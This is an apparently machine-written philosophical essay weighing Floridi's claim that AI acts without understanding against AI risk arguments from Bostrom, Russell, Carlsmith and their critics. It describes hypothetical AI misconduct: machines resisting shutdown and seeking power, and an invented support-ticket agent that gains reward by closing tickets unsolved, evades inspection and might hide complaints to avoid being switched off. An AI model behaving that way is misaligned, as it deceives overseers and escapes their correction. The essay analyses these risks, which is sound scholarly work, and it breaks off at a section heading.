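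A current coding agent, a language model that writes and tests software, is interactive because it reads error messages and tries something else. It also looks autonomous to its user, since it can work for hours after a single request. But an engineer who observes the underlying network sees that every change of state has a stimulus, because the network computes each piece of text only in response to earlier text, some of which it has just produced. Whether the agent is adaptable also depends on the observer. The network's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, but the agent may keep notes on a project and handle the same request differently next week. The user sees a new rule where the engineer sees the old one applied to a longer input that now includes the notes.

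One can redescribe any learning system as following a fixed rule. If θ stands for the system's adjustable settings, the rule *f*_θ changes whenever θ does. But if we count θ as part of the state, making the state the pair (*s*, θ), the rule for the whole system never changes. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses a similar contrast, between the user's view and the designer's, against Floridi and Sanders. It argues that an agent whose control table cannot be modified is not a moral agent when viewed from the designer's level.

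Floridi and Sanders can accept the redescription, since they already hold that agency depends on the level of abstraction. The larger difficulty is how many things qualify as agents. They count animals and organisations as possible moral agents and admit that the main drawback of their approach is a bigger class of agents. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) also notes that the criteria leave out goals, even though designers typically build artificial systems to achieve specific objectives. And if a thermostat can be an agent, the criteria alone can't explain why a coding agent is remarkable. Floridi's answer, which he gives to ISSNAF, is that machines have always worked mindlessly, but people now give them tasks that until recently needed a mind.

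### The dishwasher and its envelope

Floridi distinguishes two projects called AI. One tries to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour, and the other tries to produce intelligence itself. He thinks the first has succeeded spectacularly and the second has made no progress. He compares AI to a dishwasher. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a debate on his 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the result is indistinguishable from washing by hand, although the process is drastically different. The clean dishes therefore aren't evidence that anything inside the machine resembles a person washing them.

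A robot washing dishes at an ordinary sink would have to tell a greasy glass from a clean one and hold it without breaking it. A dishwasher needs neither ability, because its designers built a closed box with racks, jets and hot water, and its owner puts the glass in the right place. In robotics, a robot's envelope is the space in which it operates. Floridi uses "enveloping" to mean redesigning the world around a machine so that the machine can succeed in it.

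In his terms, enveloping turns difficult tasks into complex ones. A difficult task takes skill, as tying a shoelace does, while a complex one takes a lot of computation. Machines lack skill but have plenty of computing power, so enveloping is worthwhile even if it makes the task enormously more complex.

Floridi uses games to show where AI works best. The rules of chess are constitutive: they generate all the acceptable moves, and chess doesn't exist without them. The rules of football only constrain an activity that is possible without them. People can kick a ball without any rules, and the rules forbid some ways of playing but don't determine what the players do. Floridi argues that if people can turn an activity into a game with constitutive rules, a machine can generate all its own training data and become the best player in the world, as AlphaZero did.

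Programming fits this account well, since a computer language has strict rules and a program either passes its tests or fails them, but ordinary conversation fits it badly. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes an earlier truce between minds and machines, in which computers could beat people in constrained, rule-governed domains, but open conversation and humour seemed to require a common sense that nobody could program. Language models ended this truce. Floridi could reply that digitisation had already enveloped language by turning books and conversations into data. That is true in a sense, but it reduces enveloping to little more than the fact that computers need digital input. People did not rewrite their novels and conversations to suit machines, and no set of rules generates every good reply to a joke.

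Enveloping is also a moral issue for Floridi. He says in the ISSNAF interview that we are digitising the world to fit AI instead of making AI intelligent enough to fit the world, and that this is a choice. In the Syndicate debate, Alessandro Blasimme asks how far people are the ends of this process and how far they are only its means.

### The decoupling thesis from 2023 to 2026

Floridi applied these ideas to language models in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He says that the models use statistics on the form of texts to do what people do by working with their meaning. He only partly accepts the popular description of the models as "stochastic parrots", because he thinks parrots are more intelligent than any AI and because the models do more than repeat, combining old material into new text. He compares the models to a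 lazy student who takes a little from each of a dozen recommended readings and hands in a coherent essay without understanding much.

He then argues that "we have liberated agency from intelligence." An agent no longer needs to understand or reflect on anything to act successfully. He calls this *agere sine intelligere*, acting without understanding.

Floridi stresses that this agency includes learning. A sea wave can change a beach, but it can't learn to do so better. ChatGPT can improve its behaviour, and Floridi credits a colleague, Vincent Wang, with pointing out that much of its advance over GPT-3 came from reinforcement learning. He says that people used to meet this kind of agency only in animals and in the gods and spirits they believed in, but have now built it themselves.

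In 2025 he published a longer paper under the same main title, in which he calls the underlying claim the multiple realisability of agency. Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if systems with very different materials and workings can have it. Money is an example, since coins, paper and database entries can all be money. Floridi claims that agency is also multiply realisable, so an animal, a company and a program can all be agents without sharing a mind. On his view, AI is another way of realising agency, and we need not suppose that it realises intelligence.

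The examples do not give this claim enough support. Since the 1960s, philosophers have used multiple realisability to argue that minds, too, could exist in something other than a brain. If agency can exist in software as well as in animals, Floridi has to explain why intelligence cannot.

The Italian book *La differenza fondamentale* ("The Fundamental Difference") followed the same year and won the international non-fiction section of the Strega Prize. In its first part, Floridi blames the popular picture of AI on the mutually reinforcing habits of describing machines as minds and minds as machines. In *Esto no es inteligencia*, the Spanish edition, Floridi (2026) predicts that people will come to use "AI" as they now use "HP" (horsepower), without expecting an engine to resemble a horse. He adds that creating agency without intelligence is as great a "miracle" as creating new intelligent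 beings would have been, though a very different one.

The comparison with horsepower supports his argument less than it seems to. A 100-horsepower engine is not an animal, but it has real power in the same physical sense as a horse. If intelligence were like that, a machine that performed well enough would have real intelligence without being an animal.

The 2026 restatements are shorter and blunter. Floridi tells ISSNAF that people have long assumed that effective action requires someone who understands its point, even if it is only a sheepdog rounding up sheep. He describes AI's success as a divorce between completing a task and the intelligence we would need to complete it, where others had announced a marriage between machines and intelligence. He says his phone plays chess far better than he does but understands no more than his grandmother's coffee pot. He also concludes that people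 remain morally responsible for what such systems do. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a Floridi lecture, extends the list of things AI lacks to "understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning".

### Discovery or definition

None of these statements defines intelligence, but Floridi usually mentions it together with understanding, thinking, reasoning and grasping the point of an action. It isn't unique to humans, because the parrot and the sheepdog have some. It also isn't the ability to do things well, because the phone plays chess well but has no intelligence.

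Floridi defines agency by what a system does and intelligence by what underlies its actions, so under his definitions a system can have agency without intelligence. If he had defined both by performance, a system that acted successfully across a wide range of tasks would have counted as intelligent.

Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli similarly observe in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI uncontroversially has some intelligence if the word means a capacity for complex behaviour, but that the matter is much more controversial if it requires genuine understanding, and perhaps conscious thought. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, also thinks that whether solving problems amounts to intelligence probably depends on the definition. Floridi has conceded that if someone wants to call better data processing "thinking", the remaining dispute is linguistic.

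*Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* reverses the thesis, arguing that AI is intelligence without agency. It holds that books, databases and algorithms can contain intelligence, but that only living things can be agents, because agency requires independence, intention and creativity. The two positions need not disagree about how any existing program behaves. Their opposite conclusions come largely from whether they reserve the word "intelligence" or the word "agency" for living things.

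Floridi's thesis still includes a factual claim. People expected certain tasks to require understanding, so if machines now do them without it, we have learned something about those tasks. But to show this, Floridi needs evidence that the machines lack understanding, rather than just assuming it.

There is good evidence that a chess program doesn't understand chess. Its designers know how it works, and it can do nothing outside chess, not even explain the rules to a beginner. A language model can explain the rules, write a chess program and discuss why people enjoy the game. These abilities don't prove that it understands chess, but they remove the most obvious reason for denying it. The coffee pot comparison is therefore fair for the program on Floridi's phone but much weaker for a language model.

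In 2023 Floridi cited the failures of language models as part of his evidence that they understand nothing of the texts they produce. When he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it gave a silly answer. He remarked that such errors soon disappear as the models improve. He also noted that the models sometimes struggled with simple mathematics. By 2026 he listed advanced mathematics among the things that AI does without understanding. He did not treat this kind of success as evidence against his thesis, although he had used the earlier failures to support it.

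Probability theory shows the error in this argument. Let *U* be the hypothesis that a system understands a kind of question. If the system is as likely to succeed without understanding as with it, then *P*(success | *U*) = *P*(success | not *U*). Since the system must either succeed or fail, failure is also equally likely on both hypotheses, and its failure on the question about Laura was no evidence against understanding. So if that failure was evidence against understanding, success must be evidence for it.

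Floridi can fairly reply that success and failure need not be equally strong evidence about understanding. Suppose that a system answers 99% of such questions correctly if it understands them and 90% if it doesn't. A failure is then ten times as likely without understanding (10% against 1%), while a success is only 1.1 times as likely with it, so a single correct answer shows very little. But fifty independent successes would together be strong evidence, because 1.1 multiplied by itself fifty times is about 117. Real successes are not independent, and some of the questions may have been in the model's training data, which is a good reason to discount the successes but not to ignore them altogether.

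The evidence that could refute the thesis therefore depends on what Floridi means by understanding. If he means the ability to use information flexibly in unfamiliar situations, ordinary tests could refute it. If he means a conscious grasp of meaning, no behaviour could. But the thesis would then set no limit on what machines can do or how dangerous they can become, and the same is true of his argument about zeros. He could also mean that understanding requires a certain internal organisation, such as a model of the things a text is about. Researchers could then look for that organisation inside the network, as some already do.

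In his short statements of the thesis, Floridi doesn't say which of these meanings he intends or what result would change his mind. This is awkward for him, because he calls the singularitarians' beliefs dogmas on the ground that no evidence could count against them.

### Critics of his concept of agency

Other critics accept much of what Floridi says about understanding but doubt that he is justified in using the word "agency". Wong (2025) lists him among those who assume that artificial systems can act, without asking whether or how this is possible. This is slightly unfair to Floridi, who gave three criteria for agency in 2004, though the 2023 article cites that work without repeating them.

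The philosopher Maud van Lier attacks both halves of the thesis in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, a 2023 response to Floridi. Van Lier first argues that language models are not free of intelligence, because they do not produce meaningful texts by themselves. A user writes the prompt, judges the answer and asks for corrections, as Floridi himself advises. A "collaborative agent" made up of a person and a model produces the text, and the person is intelligent. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, similarly places the agency in the whole system and not in ChatGPT.

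Van Lier concedes, however, that the model itself can generate text without understanding. The disagreement with Floridi is about whether to describe the model or the pair, and Floridi's method allows both. Van Lier's argument has also weakened as models need less supervision. A user can give a coding agent the goal of writing a program and return hours later to judge the result, but the agent will have done most of the work alone.

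The second objection is that Floridi's concept of an agent is too broad to explain anything. Van Lier quotes a passage in which Floridi and Sanders call a person named Jan an agent if he initiates a transformation in his environment, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. They say that Jan is no different from an earthquake on this account. Van Lier replies that "cause" or "force" would describe both equally well, and that any explanation now has to come from adjectives such as "moral" or "intelligence-free".

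This objection works against the loose definition, but the three criteria are stricter. They exclude an earthquake because it doesn't learn, and Floridi makes the same point by contrasting ChatGPT with a sea wave. The learning thermostat still meets the criteria, though most philosophers of action would want to exclude it.

Van Lier prefers the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but it settles when, how fast and by which route it gets to its food. Such behaviour follows stable patterns, but the agent can always depart from them. A language model fits this description in a way, because it picks each word partly at random. But van Lier leaves open whether this is enough, and asks whether a model can choose not to answer, or settle anything without a prompt.

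A year later, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) proposed a threshold for agency, which requires that an agent's actions and goals always depend on its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its environment. They thought one could perhaps build such a system by combining two existing designs, one that simulates characters with memories and another that plans and runs chemistry experiments. Van Lier's doubts about whether language models are agents therefore apply to the models of the time and do not rule out artificial agents in general.

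Barandiaran and Almendros set a higher bar, which they take from theories that root the mind in the living body. They argue that a language model fails two conditions for autonomous agency and partly fails a third:

- Individuality. An agent is the product of its own activity, as an organism is when it maintains and repairs itself. A language model isn't, and what it does doesn't even affect it directly.
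- Normativity. An agent generates its own norms or goals, while a model's goals come from elsewhere.
- Interactional asymmetry. An agent is the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its environment. A model partly fails here, since it waits for someone to begin.

Recent systems challenge some of these claims. In reinforcement learning, a model's own attempts change it, though only because developers have set up the process. A coding agent starts hundreds of interactions with files and tools after a single request, so it fails the third condition less clearly than a chatbot does. The second condition remains the hardest to meet, unless goals acquired in training count as the system's own. One reason to count them is that people acquire many of their own goals from evolution and upbringing.

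Barandiaran and Almendros would call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks, rather than an agent. They argue that the choice of word matters because minds in nature arose from the evolution of agency, not from playing chess, so anyone who grants that language models are agents has placed them on a path towards having minds. This is awkward for Floridi, who wants to call the models agents but deny that they are any step towards minds. His best answer is that minds arose from the kind of agency organisms have, with a body to keep alive, and that his three criteria describe a much weaker kind.

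Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, reject any single threshold between agents and everything else. They think philosophers are wrong to take the adult human as the standard for agency, and technologists are wrong to deny any real difference between people and programs. As an example of the technologists' mistake, they cite a tweet in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called himself a stochastic parrot and added "and so r u".

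They propose studying degrees and kinds of agency, especially social agency, which is the capacity to respond to social norms and intervene in relations between people. One example is CarynAI, a chatbot version of the influencer Caryn Marjorie. In May 2023 it had about a thousand customers, each paying a dollar a minute for a "virtual girlfriend". Another is an assistant Google planned for its video calls, which would attend a meeting in someone's place and present their main points. If everyone sent one, no people would be at the meeting. Neither example depends on whether the software understands anything, so Floridi could accept both. But they also show the limits of the three criteria, because a learning thermostat meets them too, even though it will never change how people date.

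In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung distinguishes agents more finely by profiling five features: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A thermostat scores low on nearly all of them. A coding agent scores well on planning and, if it has access to real computer systems, on impact, though philosophers can still argue about whether it acts for reasons. The profile keeps the useful part of Floridi's thesis, that a system can do a great deal without a human kind of mind, and also shows differences between systems that the word "agent" alone hides.

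Sven Nyholm, who argues against Floridi in *Contemporary Debates*, doubts that agency belongs in the definition of AI. He thinks it is an open question whether AI systems are agents in any philosophically interesting sense, and that a definition should not settle it in advance. The abstract of his talk *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* (PhilTech Talks) points out that Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI risk researchers, also defines AI in terms of agency. The definition therefore does not by itself favour either Floridi or the people he criticises.

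## The reply of AI risk researchers: danger needs competence, not understanding

Floridi holds that machines can act successfully without understanding anything. AI risk researchers can accept this and still think such machines are dangerous, because their argument depends on what a system can do and which outcomes it works towards. Nick Bostrom supplied two of the argument's main ideas in 2012, and Stuart Russell explained in 2019 how a machine might acquire a harmful goal. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the whole argument as a series of premises.

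### Intelligence in the service of any goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps lead to a given result. A chess program has some of this skill, though only in chess. Floridi says the same program has no intelligence, because he uses the word for the understanding behind the moves. Bostrom is concerned with how well a system performs, and even allows for a powerful one so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires.

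Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

The main reason to believe the thesis is that a search for good plans works in much the same way whatever the goal. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article taken from his 2019 book, Russell points out that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

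Bostrom admits some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more serious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being might see what is morally right and be moved by it. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty moral insight requires. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational, but the man could still plan very well around it, for instance by scheduling all his painful appointments for Tuesdays.

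Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility, not how easy such systems would be to build. This matters because Floridi thinks logical possibility counts for very little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then writing as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. The thesis implies only that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not necessarily be good, so anyone who expects it to have bad goals needs further reasons.

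### Why different goals lead to similar plans

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

- Self-preservation. An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists in the future.
- Keeping its present goals. An agent that will want something else tomorrow won't spend tomorrow working for what it wants today.
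- Becoming more intelligent, since better decisions help with most goals.
- Better technology.
- More resources.

None of these tendencies needs to involve a feeling. Bostrom avoids Steve Omohundro's word for them, "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. Few people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because failing to would interfere with almost everything else they want.

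A modest goal does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it is 99% sure that it has succeeded. One more inspection would make it 99.9% sure, and another 99.99%. If inspections use up nothing the agent cares about, it will always prefer one more, along with the resources to carry it out. But it will stop if each inspection uses up even a little of something it values. For example, if success is worth 1 to the agent and it loses 0.001 with each inspection, it will do the first, which adds 0.009, but not the second, which adds only 0.0009.

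Bostrom adds other limits to the thesis. An agent may not find extra resources worth acquiring if it can't use them easily, and rivals of similar strength complicate the calculation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the thesis with a formal model and finds at least some truth in it. However, the thesis may have little predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, a description that fits the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind much better than today's systems.

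### How a wrong goal gets into a machine

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) argues that people will give machines harmful goals by mistake. In what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, machines have no objectives of their own, so engineers choose an objective and build a machine to achieve it. But nobody can write down everything that people care about, and a machine that optimises an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning in 1960, after seeing a program learn to play draughts far better than the man who wrote it.

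Russell imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours, because this is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs.

Russell also gives a real example, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which are typically designed to maximise clicks. Such an algorithm can learn what each user likes, but Russell says it can also get more clicks by making users more predictable, and that people with extreme views tend to be more predictable. He blames this for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, which is a lot to attribute to one mechanism. But the example still shows how software with no grasp of politics could have political effects that nobody intended.

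Russell argues that the danger from an AI depends on its "competence, not consciousness", and supports this with a thought experiment. Someone gives you a program, and you work out from its code that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity. You then learn that running the program also creates a conscious mind. Your prediction stays the same, because you based it on the code.

Russell uses the word "intelligent" very differently from Floridi. He calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived, so even a bacterium that swims towards sugar has a little intelligence. He also says that the bacterium never learns. It would therefore fail Floridi and Sanders's test for being an agent, which requires adaptability.

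Russell's article answers several common reasons for not worrying about superintelligence:

- People can always switch the machine off. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine would have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it. It need not want to live. It only has to recognise that it will fail at its task if it is off.
- Machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues. Russell replies that self-preservation will arise anyway, as a means to other goals.
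- Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people do, but this has not given them control over their future. Floridi, who doubts that intelligence is a single phenomenon, faces the same reply.
- A program clever enough to subvert society would understand the harm it was doing, according to Rodney Brooks. Russell replies that it might well understand, but the harm would not count as a problem under its objective.

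The answer to Brooks matters most for the dispute with Floridi, because there the researchers grant that the machine understands and argue that this would not help. The answers about switching off and self-preservation are too confident. A machine will resist being switched off only if it can foresee the shutdown, has some way to prevent it, and has no other goal that outweighs the benefit of staying on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usefulness of self-preservation does not establish a catastrophic shutdown problem without substantial further assumptions.

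Russell also complains that the sceptics have "not even tried to explain" why superintelligence will never arrive, but Floridi had been trying to explain this since 2015.

### The argument in six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a version of the argument that requires neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion. It concerns systems with three properties:

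- Advanced capability. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness. Their models are good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or kept power over people.

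Carlsmith restated the argument in 2025, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reproduces that version in order to criticise it. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. By 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with these three properties.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems, whose goals are acceptable to people, than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
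4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in ways that have a large impact.
5. This problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In the 2021 version, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so their probabilities multiply. If each of the six premises had a 60% chance of being true, the conclusion would have a chance of 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Carlsmith's own estimate in April 2021 was also about 5%, though he assigned the premises different probabilities. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He describes these figures as subjective and highly unstable.

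Carlsmith focuses on power to separate this danger from ordinary accidents. He fears systems that would work against attempts to correct them. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not try to stop the cleanup.

None of the premises mentions consciousness or understanding. Premise 1 comes closest, with its mention of strategic awareness, which Carlsmith defines by what the system can do. The system should be able to work out, roughly as well as people can, what would happen if, for example, it tried to stop them from switching it off, and it should use that knowledge in its plans. He adds that it doesn't matter whether a system "really" plans, so long as it comes close enough for us to predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner.

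How this bears on Floridi depends on which kind of understanding he means. Every premise could be true even if machines lacked any conscious grasp of meaning. But premise 1 requires something like the flexible use of information in unfamiliar situations, so a good reason to think machines will never manage this would be a good reason to reject the argument.

### What Floridi grants and what he does not

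Floridi expects machines to outdo people at more and more tasks. This expectation and his thesis of agency without intelligence support part of the risk researchers' argument. Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability requires AI to outperform people only at some tasks that confer power. Floridi already counts medical diagnosis and advanced mathematics among the things AI does, so it would be odd for him to insist that it could never hack or persuade.

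Floridi has not granted that these systems will plan in general. His account of enveloping suggests many machines, each good at one task in surroundings that suit it, and combining a dishwasher with a chess program doesn't produce a system that can plan strategically. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. He notes that people have often been wrong to claim that AI will need some human ability for a task because humans use it for that task. This is close to Floridi's own thesis, and it counts against assuming that better performance must come with planning.

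Carlsmith still expects planning systems because they would be useful for tasks such as running a business or designing experiments. He also describes how simpler programs might be combined into one. One program predicts a company's earnings, another proposes plans to raise them, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. The combined system plans to make money, although no single program has that goal. Coding agents already make and revise plans over many steps, so it is hard to argue that software can't plan at all.

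Floridi hasn't granted strategic awareness either. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, models only the Go board. A language model trained on a large part of the internet isn't limited in this way, and Carlsmith remarks that such training is poorly suited to keeping a system from learning about its own situation. But a system that can write accurately about off switches doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it acts.

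The reply also does not establish that AI systems have persistent goals. Carlsmith does not assume that a system's goals are constant or long-term. But Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies only to goals that extend into the future, and an agent whose task takes an hour has little reason to preserve itself after that. Floridi can reasonably say that lasting purposes still belong to the people who use these systems. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether training also gives the systems purposes of their own.

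### An agent that closes support tickets

An invented example shows where understanding would make a difference. A company trains an AI agent to handle support tickets (customers' requests for help) and gives it one point for every ticket it closes. In a day, the agent can solve and close 60 tickets, or close 100 without solving any. The company wants problems solved, so closing tickets unsolved is worth nothing to it. But doing so earns the agent 100 points instead of 60, so once the agent has tried it, training will make the agent do it more often.

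This can happen whether the agent understands nothing about customers or knows exactly how annoyed they will be, because this knowledge doesn't change the points.

Now suppose that the company inspects a random share *q* of the closed tickets and deducts *d* points for each one it finds unsolved. An agent that solves nothing can expect

100 × (1 − *qd*)

points a day. If the company inspects 10% of tickets and deducts 5 points each time, this comes to 50. Solving tickets honestly still earns 60, so training now favours honest work.

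But suppose the agent can predict which tickets the company will inspect. It can then solve those and close the rest unsolved. Solving a ticket takes 1/60 of a day and closing one unsolved takes 1/100, so the number *N* that it can close in a day satisfies

*N* × (0.1/60 + 0.9/100) = 1,

which gives about 94. The agent earns 94 points with no deductions and helps about nine customers instead of 60. A better understanding of the inspectors has made the outcome worse.

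Understanding would improve the outcome if it affected what the agent was trying to do. The company could give points only when a reliable judge confirmed that the problem was solved, so the dishonest policy would earn nothing. Or the agent might have learned in earlier training to care about helping customers, and would then use its understanding to help them.

Thorstad thinks something like this is already true of language models. He argues that they have a good grasp of morality, which makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

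This is decent evidence against Russell's story as a prediction of how a language model would interpret an instruction. It is weaker evidence about the ticket agent, whose faulty objective is a score that shapes its behaviour in training, not an instruction it interprets. An answer to a hypothetical question also can't show what the model would do after being rewarded for cheating.

The ticket agent is still a nuisance and not a threat to humanity, because customers complain and a manager changes the scoring. But suppose complaints would lead the manager to switch off the cheating agent at noon, leaving it with 50 points instead of 100. Hiding them could then raise its score by up to 50 points. To do this, the agent would need a model of how complaints reach the manager, a plan to stop them and some way to intercept them. That requires general planning and strategic awareness, which Floridi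 has not granted.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad mainly objects to the step from misaligned goals to catastrophic power-seeking. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first may be true, but the second goes further, and the third is much stronger. He says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

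He adds that misalignment can be trivial. A machine that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He also finds the known examples of learned goals going wrong too mild to support the argument, and many of them involve very simple systems. In one example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

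Thorstad is right that premise 4 doesn't follow from the usefulness of power alone. But the bank example shows only that scruples can outweigh an incentive in someone who has them. Premise 3 concerns whether developers can reliably give machines such scruples. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), describes the argument more cautiously, as purporting to show that dangerous power-seeking is likely under certain assumptions. That description seems right, because the argument identifies a possible route to disaster whose likelihood depends on what goals real systems acquire and how strongly those goals restrain them.

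### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon attack the argument's logic. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI could realistically arrive, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

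Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence like ours, only greater, and in premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning in this way, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. They think premise 2 fails if both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes for ethical reasons, and change them, so a machine that greatly exceeded people in virtually every domain should be able to do this too.

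If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt premise 1. Go programs already play far better than any human, but they are harmless because they can't think about anything except Go. To become dangerous, such a program would have to think about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if it is turned off. They think it is arbitrary to assume that a program could realise this but couldn't realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

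Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Pursuing a goal well includes working out which facts bear on it, so an instrumentally intelligent machine can consider facts beyond the game board. It can also consider whether it ought to have a different goal, but it can only compare goals by the standard its present goal provides. A paperclip maximiser would favour the goal that leads to the most paperclips, which will usually be the one it already has.

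Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

This reply assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a fixed final goal, and Häggström admits that this is somewhat circular. His argument would mostly fail if three disputed claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He is sceptical of this combination but does not rule it out. If it had a 30% chance of being true and would remove the danger completely, a risk of 10% would fall to 7%. But the danger might remain even if all three claims were true. Bostrom has considered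 the possibility that the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly moral machine might convert human brains into something that produces more pleasure.

Cannon also invited criticism on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One participant offered AIXI-tl, a mathematically defined agent that needs far too much computation for anyone to build, as an example of a superintelligence with a stable goal. Müller's side answered that AIXI can't reason about its goals. That may be correct, but it doesn't help their argument much, because if a system could be that capable without reasoning about its goals, instrumental intelligence might be enough to make it dangerous.

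Another participant used humans as examples. Andrew Wiles worked for years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, others devote their lives to reaching nirvana, and Hitler was generally intelligent too. Evidently, general intelligence is compatible with very different goals, some of them monstrous, and being able to reflect on those goals doesn't guarantee that they improve.

The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers "blindly devoted to paperclips" from "superhuman at everything" without further argument, but it doesn't defeat the argument for existential risk. Carlsmith names the abilities his version requires and doesn't use the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon give a reason to think that the goals of very capable systems might change in ways that are hard to predict, possibly for the better. They also concede that highly capable instrumental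 AI could cause significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, though they would not call such AI superintelligence.

Floridi cannot easily use their objection, which is reassuring only if a powerful machine would understand enough about ethics to question its goals. He says that machines understand nothing. If he is right, a machine that outperformed people at planning would have no moral insight to restrain it.

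## Whether language models understand what they write

Floridi's claim that machines understand nothing is hardest to defend for language models, because they give the strongest impression of understanding. "Understanding" can mean at least three things here, and an argument about one of them may have no bearing on the others:

- Conscious grasp. The system experiences what words mean, as a person does on getting a joke.
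- Reference. The system's words are about things in the world, so that its "Paris" picks out the city.
- A working model. The system contains a representation of what a text is about, and uses it to reach conclusions it could not get by copying.

Floridi denies that language models have any of these.

### Three tests of GPT-3

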